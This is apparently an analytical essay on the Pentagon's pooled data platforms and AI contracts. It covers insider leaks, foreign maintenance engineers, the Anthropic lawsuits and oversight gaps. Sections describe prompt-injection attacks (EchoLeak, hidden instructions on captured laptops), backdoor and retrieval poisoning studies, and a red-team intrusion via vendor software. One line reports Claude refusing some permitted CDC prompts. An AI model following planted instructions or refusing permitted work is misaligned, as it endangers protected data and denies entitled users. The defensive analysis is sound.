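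The rule suits documents better than platforms, because the author of a guide has to foresee which combinations would be revealing. The War Data Platform's 700 or so sources can be combined in threes in about 57 million ways. A combination may also exist for only a few seconds, in the answer to a question. If a planner uploads the squadron's three files to GenAI.mil and asks when the jets will leave, the model may write a secret date on a system approved only for unclassified data.

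The best practical defense is to release less detail. Weekly fuel totals for a region are good enough for the people who buy fuel, and they hide one squadron's order. Before connecting a new source, the department could also ask testers with security clearances to use a model to search for combinations of data that reveal sensitive information. Neither measure helps with information that is already public, such as a spouse's post about a canceled vacation.

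### What one cleared person can take

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and State Department cables from the secret network and gave them to WikiLeaks. Many of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq. Manning could read them because the State Department had put them there as part of the push for wider sharing after September 11. The State Department then suspended that access, and the Pentagon restricted the use of removable disks to copy files. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats.

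These measures did not stop Jack Teixeira, who helped run computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. He needed access to the systems for his job, but he did not need to read most of the reports on them.

Investigators found that people had confused access to classified systems with need-to-know, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. Some members of the unit knew that Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, though investigators found no evidence that the supervisors knew of the leak. Nobody supervised the night shift properly. Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people, including two colonels, and the Air Force gave the mission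 of Teixeira's group to other units. The Air Force also said it had improved its enforcement of need-to-know and clarified who must report worrying behavior, but its announcement included no measure of whether either change worked.

Hegseth's catalogs show a would-be leaker what data exists, though they don't give anyone new permissions. AI search matters more, because it makes existing permissions much easier to use. Someone like Teixeira used to have to guess search terms and open files one at a time. With an AI assistant, the same person could ask for everything on Ukrainian air defenses and get a summary within a minute. The inspector general's findings on Advana's access forms suggest that many accounts can reach more data than their owners need, and the difficulty of searching by hand has probably kept some of that extra access from doing harm.

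Central logging helps the department's investigators. When data is scattered, they have to collect separate records from every database owner. On a shared platform, one log could show that a network technician had been asking about air defenses at three in the morning. A question in plain English also reveals more about a person's motives than a list of file names. But the log has to include every passage the software retrieved, because one answer may draw on forty documents that the user never opened.

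But Teixeira's colleagues had noticed his behavior without such a log, so better logging might only have given the unit more warnings to ignore. A daily limit on how much each account can retrieve would be more dependable because it works even when nobody is monitoring use overnight. Without a limit, pooling data seems likely to make the next big leak larger, even if it also makes the leaker easier to catch.

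### Engineers in China

A supplier's staff may be able to reach the data without an account on the platform if they maintain the computers it runs on. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Those systems held data up to IL5, the same level as GenAI.mil, including material that directly supports military operations.

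The Pentagon requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed in the commands for the foreign engineers:

1. An engineer in China filed a ticket to fix a problem.
2. An escort in the United States picked it up and met the engineer in a video call.
3. The engineer sent over the commands.
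4. The escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system.

Escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but listing technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff every month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that if a script with an innocent name did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He thought the damage would be limited because the engineers could disrupt only some systems.

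Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that it had told the government about the escorts. But ProPublica later found that the security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers. No one has published evidence that any of the engineers attacked the systems, but the escorts could not follow the engineers' work well enough to reliably detect an attack.

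Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the code, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. In September the department limited cloud maintenance to "personnel from non-adversarial countries", required technically qualified escorts, and told companies to log every command with the names and countries of the people involved, according to ProPublica's summary of the rules. A law that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires Hegseth to prevent people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the department's clouds directly or indirectly.

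These rules deal with the worst of the problem, but they stop short of Hegseth's public demand that no engineer from *any* foreign country maintain the department's systems. An American who can properly check a foreign engineer's code could often have written it, so the new requirement for escorts removes much of the saving from using foreign engineers. Companies will therefore be tempted to interpret "qualified" loosely.

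The law also required Hegseth to brief Congress on the controls' effectiveness by June 1, 2026, and then yearly for three years. The briefings do not appear to be public. When ProPublica asked whether the Pentagon's own investigation had found any harm, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment.

### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The test took place under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and office software, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. They did not reach model weights, source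 code or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's strongest defenses seem to have worked. Cathedral attacked the company's own software for several days without success before turning to the office tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* report. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day. But the agents saw some customers' contact details and account records. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*, said the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better.

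Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. On the published facts, Anthropic is right that nobody came close to accessing the most valuable files. Business records can still help a spy, because a list of the employees who deal with a military customer shows whom to bribe or impersonate.

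The same weakness appeared in April, when a small group of outsiders gained access to a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address in a contractor's environment (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). The Pentagon's switch to other suppliers doesn't remove the risk, because those suppliers also buy office software and hire contractors. An isolated classified network protects the military's files from this kind of break-in much better than it protects an AI company's plans, staff lists and original model weights.

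### Foreign money in the suppliers

Foreign governments may also gain influence over a supplier by investing in it. Defense One described Grok as "Saudi- and Qatari-backed" when Hegseth announced that it was coming to Pentagon networks. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic, and the state-backed Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI.

An investor might get a board seat or confidential reports, or a company hoping to build data centers in the Gulf might find it awkward to refuse a favor. These concerns are more realistic than a government reading a company's customer files, which a small stake does not allow. Companies with classified contracts must disclose foreign ownership to the Pentagon, which can require them to keep investors away from the work. The Pentagon has not published what it required of these suppliers, and there appears to be no public evidence that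 an investor has obtained military data.

Congress has been stricter about rivals. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 bars the department from using certain AI systems, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A ban on Chinese products does little about friendly states' investments in American ones.

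### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from reference material. If someone hides an instruction in a document, the model may follow it. Engineers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

The danger grows with what the model can do. A hostile document may lead a chatbot to write a bad summary, but it may lead an agent that can search databases and send messages to look up unrelated files and put them where the attacker can read them. The programmer Simon Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside.

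Microsoft's Copilot assistant had all of these. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed an attack they called EchoLeak, in which an attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email along with company files, follow the instructions and leak information from the files. The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

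Anthropic measured the problem in August 2025 in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. It tried 123 attacks on an agent that used a web browser, and 23.6% worked without added safeguards, compared with 11.2% with them. By November the company had reduced the rate to about 1% for a newer model but still described the remaining risk as meaningful. Results like these depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses by adapting their attacks to each one, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Many of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

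Intelligence agencies cannot easily avoid hostile text, because much of their job is reading what enemies write. A foreign officer who expects the Americans to capture a laptop could leave instructions on it for an AI agent that reads its files. An agent that followed them on a closed network could not easily send files to the officer, but it could copy compartmented material into a widely shared report or leave a ship out of a list.

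The stronger defenses limit what a deceived agent can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that plans each task from the user's request alone and has a separate model, with no tools, read the untrusted text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles secrets. The system wouldn't stop a hostile document from making a summary wrong, so someone would still need to check important answers against the sources.

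### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also try to change what a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much false data this takes. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a short trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model behaved normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

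With 100 documents the attack was unreliable, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was still vulnerable, though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. So the department can't rely on a large volume of clean data to make a small amount of poisoned data harmless.

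The study has limits that matter for the Pentagon. It trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and would be noticed at once. Making a model misidentify one type of missile launcher would be more useful to an enemy but might be harder. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers put the documents into the training set themselves, which an outsider would find difficult with classified files.

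Enemies control some of what the military collects. A country could paint an odd mark on its decoy launchers for years, so that American analysts label hundreds of pictures of the marked decoys as launchers. A model trained on those pictures might rely on the mark and miss real launchers without it. No one has publicly reported this happening to a Pentagon model.

Retrieval is open to a simpler attack. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false texts for each targeted question to a library of millions, and models then gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. An insider who can add documents could do this, and so could an outsider if the library includes public websites. An administrator who finds the false texts can delete them.

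The best-documented attempt to feed propaganda to AI models involves public chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found false claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see. But military analysts often ask about obscure places and events that few good sources cover.

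To defend a training set, developers need the same record of its documents that they need for recalls. They can also compare models trained with and without a suspect source, but they can't test every possible trigger. The format and range checks that the inspector general wanted on Advana would catch a garbled record but miss a false one that is well written.

### What zero trust and encryption protect

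The Pentagon's main defense against theft is zero trust, in which a network checks the user, device and permissions for each request, even from people already inside it. The department's 2022 strategy lists 91 basic activities, such as keeping an inventory of devices, that its components must complete by the end of September 2027. It lists another 61 for more advanced protection. The 2021 data decrees also call for encryption, which makes stored or transmitted data unreadable without a key.

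| Threat | What encryption does | What zero trust does |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from harmless records | Nothing if the user may read them | Little, unless the rules cover combinations |
| A cleared leaker | Nothing, because the system decrypts files for permitted users | Limits which files the person can open, and records it |
| A supplier's engineer | Helps if the engineer can't get the keys | Helps if the checks also cover maintenance |
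| Planted instructions | Nothing | Limits what a deceived agent can reach |
| False data | Related digital signatures can show later tampering, but not a lie in the original | Limits who can change the data |

Software normally has to decrypt a document before an AI model can read it, so the text is exposed in the server's memory while the model works. Special chips can protect that memory, but the department has not said how widely it uses them for its models.

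Some published evidence suggests that zero trust works. Department testers attacked Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email and documents, and reported in 2024 that it met all 91 basic requirements and nearly all the advanced ones. This is better evidence than a checklist, since the testers behaved like real intruders. But Flank Speed runs on Microsoft's cloud, and it evidently scored this well while senior officials didn't know who maintained that cloud. The test came the year before the public learned about the engineers in China, and nobody has said whether those engineers worked on Flank Speed.

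The department has published no comparable test of GenAI.mil or the War Data Platform, which was reviewed twice this year for other purposes. A useful test would give one team an ordinary user's account and another a supplier's maintenance access, then measure how much data each team could take before someone cut off its access.

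## Who decides what the data may be used for

Clearances, catalogs and connections determine who can reach a dataset. How those people may use it is a separate question, and AI makes it more urgent.

Suppose an Army counterintelligence unit in Virginia has bought location records for every phone near its base, as the rules on purchased data may allow. An investigator asks a model which phones visited both the base and a foreign embassy. To answer, the model has to trace the movements of thousands of Americans, nearly all of them innocent. The investigator has a clearance, an account and a valid purpose, so the access rules permit the search. The law or the department's own policies could still forbid it. So could the contract with the model's supplier, but Hegseth's strategy removes the supplier's say over how the model is used.

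### The "any lawful use" clause

AI companies normally have a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

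Under the clause, if the Army's lawyers approve the phone search, the supplier can't object under its contract. Those lawyers work for the department, and a court is unlikely to review their opinion because the people whose phones are in the records will probably never learn of the search. The clause also leaves the department free to change its own policies, because those policies are not laws. It doesn't give anyone new access to data or make anything legal that was illegal before.

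A contract can't guarantee that the model will do what an authorized user asks, either. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, even though the agency was entitled to use it. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the standard wording or announced that it met the July deadline. The main suppliers had accepted the principle before then. OpenAI's published contract language allows "all lawful purposes", and the department described its May agreements with eight companies as covering "lawful operational use". The status of smaller contracts is less clear, especially those where a language model is one component of a logistics or maintenance product. The department generally needs a company's consent to add such a term to an existing contract.

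### What Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

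In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mainly about data. It argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that today's laws don't address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, the investigator in Virginia wants a handful of phones, but the model might also work out where everyone on the base lives.

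The argument is strongest for data the government can already buy, such as location records. Congress had little reason to forbid searches that nobody had the staff to do. AI models make them practical without any change in the law, so "any lawful use" may now cover searches that Congress never considered.

The weakness of Anthropic's position is that "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition. The search in Virginia covers thousands of people to find a few possible spies. A company lawyer and an Army lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as mass surveillance, and the contract would need a way to settle the disagreement.

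Anthropic also could not have detected a violation. The court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could not see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivery. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. This arrangement protected the data about as well as any arrangement with a supplier can, but Anthropic had to trust the department to comply.

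### The department's answer

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to the court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. That month, according to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal.

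The department's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, and judges can strike down an unlawful program, but nobody outside a company can vote on its usage policy. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Shared data adds a practical problem, because if three suppliers forbade different uses, what an analyst could do with one dataset would depend on which model processed it.

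Emil Michael, the research under secretary, gave two examples of the uncertainty. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports filed in court by Anthropic linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

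The first example is a serious objection if Michael's account is right, since a commander should not have to phone a software company during an operation. The second is weaker because the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance, but that doesn't address Anthropic's main point about surveillance, which concerned kinds that may be legal. There are good arguments both for the department's view that a supplier should not write the rules and for Anthropic's view that the present rules leave a gap. Congress could satisfy both by closing the gap.

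### The ban and the two lawsuits

Anthropic refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

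Even so, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language on March 4, writing that "we are very close here". Within weeks, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
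| Statute | A procurement law that applies only to the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27: the measures were illegal | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

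The rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier but objected to the penalties it added, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

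Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it. The appeals court focused on training instead, replying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the military can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Hegseth's strategy strengthens the appeals court's point, because it calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

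But it applies to every supplier. At the May hearing, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other such model. The remaining question was whether the government could trust the company. The appeals judges largely left that judgment to Hegseth, while Lin saw the government's claim of distrust as a pretext.

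The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Any supplier that wants limits on how the military uses its model now negotiates knowing what happened to Anthropic.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). AP's *Judge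 says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably contest the California decision too. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's systems. Neither court has decided whether a model may search Americans' location records.

### The limits OpenAI and Google describe

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but says the agreement keeps the company's own limits, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it first published tied the surveillance limit to existing laws and department rules. Critics objected that this added little, since the department must already follow the law.

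In early March OpenAI announced stronger wording for the agreement, barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its service without a new agreement.

This limit comes close to what Anthropic wanted and is more specific about purchased data. It seems to forbid the search in Virginia, which tracks Americans through bought records. But the sentence begins by saying that the limit is consistent with applicable law, so a department lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover lawful counterintelligence. The lawyer might also argue that the tracking isn't "intentional", because the investigator intends to find spies and traces everyone else only incidentally.

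Google has not published its agreement for classified networks. The Information reported in April that it allows use for "any lawful government purpose". According to the report, the agreement says the model is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, the limits are closer to shared expectations than to a prohibition Google could enforce.

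OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff also give it some chance of noticing a forbidden search, a chance Anthropic never had. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, and outsiders can't test his claim.

### What Congress has asked for and required

Members of Congress have mostly asked their questions by letter. Senator Elizabeth Warren first questioned the Pentagon's xAI contract in September 2025, two months after Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In March 2026, after reports that the department would let Grok onto classified networks, she asked Hegseth for the agreement. She also asked what the department knew about the model's safeguards and how xAI handles data. She later asked for the terms of all eight classified-network agreements. The department does not appear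 to have published a reply to any of these letters.

A letter from one senator does not compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can write conditions into the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, contains several such conditions on AI and data security. The bill for fiscal 2027 would add more.

| Provision | Act | Where it stands |
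|---|---|---|
| A department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as data leakage and tampering | 2026 | Due in mid-June 2026; no published version found |
| A security framework for AI suppliers | 2026 | The department still owes it |
| A team to evaluate models, a testing sandbox and a steering committee | 2026 | Not set up by August, after the deadlines had passed |
| A ban on DeepSeek and certain other AI systems | 2026 | In force |
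| Notice to Congress when the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons | 2026 | In force |
| A trial of automated tools that protect the data AI systems use | 2027 | Not yet law |
| A demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" | 2027 | Not yet law |

The weapons provision would be a useful model for data. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive department policies, but Hegseth's memo doesn't require it to notify Congress when it does.

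Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on December 8. The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

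Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers the trial of data tools. The tools are for "data security posture management", software that searches an organization's systems for sensitive data and reports who can access it. Such a tool could find the kind of outdated accounts that the inspector general's auditors found on Advana in May, before the next audit. Section 237, on the data ecosystem, supports the aim of Hegseth's order by having the department demonstrate shared data for combat.

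Both sections deal with connecting and protecting data, and neither settles whether the investigator in Virginia may run the search. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in March would address the question more directly by forbidding the department to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but it has not become law. Unlike a company's usage policy, a statute would bind every supplier's model equally and would still apply after a change of contract. It would also have to define mass surveillance, and Anthropic and the department could not agree on a definition.

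### The Government Accountability Office's review

On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon oversees its AI. The review examines "Responsible AI", the department's program for keeping its systems safe, trustworthy and within its ethical principles. In theory, department staff would use this program to consider whether a lawful use of data is also wise.

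The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI system. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding it, and three didn't know.
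- Six had identified the system's operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

Ten systems are too few to represent the department, as the GAO acknowledged. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it describes oversight before Hegseth's order. Still, these components chose or at least knew the systems, yet several could not answer basic questions about them.

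Officials told the GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher. The count is a poor measure of how much data AI can reach, because a single use can be as large as Maven. Civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but White House rules exempt the Pentagon, so the public can see only the total.

The office meant to lead this work is small. The CDAO had permission for ten Responsible AI posts, including an ethicist, and had filled three by February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were unfinished.

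The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, four components had problems that meetings could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to find out how others had organized their oversight. The Marine Corps said the program's tools were not available on classified networks, where the department is now sending commercial models. The Air Force also complained that it could not see the data or methods behind companies' proprietary models.

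The GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, and they were still open in late October. The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on cooperation between offices.

These proposals are modest, and a charter alone won't change much. In his memo, Hegseth redefined Responsible AI partly as using models without suppliers' restrictions, and he told the CDAO to update older guidance to match. Even a fully staffed office would therefore have less to enforce than it did in 2022. But the office had seven vacancies, and the department needs more people of its own to consider lawful uses if suppliers may no longer refuse them.

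### What outsiders cannot check

Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, which he sent to senior officials separately. The memo says only that it outlines "special initiatives". The annex may contain projects that use the most sensitive intelligence, or rules that answer questions the public memo leaves open. The catalogs, the board's waivers and the standard "any lawful use" wording are also unpublished.

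The department has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A catalog of intelligence databases would show an enemy what the United States collects and, by omission, what it misses. A waiver might reveal which network was not given a security test. If a contract listed everything a model may not do, an opponent could plan around the list.

The Pentagon also has a serious case for speed. Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that the military cannot work with models "months or years old", and that each extra review gives rivals time to catch up. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-ranking official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that putting the office under the technology chief had let it "move much more quickly". An outside review of every data release would cause the delays the Pentagon is trying to avoid.

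These reasons don't cover everything the department withholds. A standard contract clause contains no military secret, since thousands of companies will have to read it. Publishing the number of waivers once a year, with a general description of the rules involved, would reveal little to an enemy and would not slow any project down.

Several official bodies can see more than the public:

**The inspector general** can examine classified programs and demand the department's records. The defense secretary may stop an audit on certain national security grounds but must tell Congress. The office's November 2024 evaluation of the CDAO, released in redacted form, recommended clearer performance measures and AI policy (DoD OIG (2024)). The office said it would keep monitoring the work. President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, then the inspector general, in January 2025, which could make a successor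 cautious. The critical audit of Advana in May 2026 suggests that the office still publishes unwelcome findings.

**Privacy and civil liberties officers** handle complaints, report to Congress and advise the department on how its programs affect individuals. They could ask why the unit in Virginia needs data on every phone instead of only those that had been at the embassy. But they usually can't block a program, and Hegseth's memo gives them no role in data disputes or waivers.

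**The intelligence committees** of the House and Senate are in the strongest position. The law requires the government to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they help set the agencies' budgets. The armed services committees oversee ordinary military data. A platform that mixes the two kinds of data could leave each set of committees with only part of the information unless they compare what they have been told.

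Congressional committees can have access to secrets and still not get a useful explanation. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, he had to notify congressional committees and state that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The California court found that his letters did not describe any alternatives the department had considered. The committees can demand fuller explanations, and for data they could start by asking for the annex, the list of waivers and the legal opinions that define "lawful".
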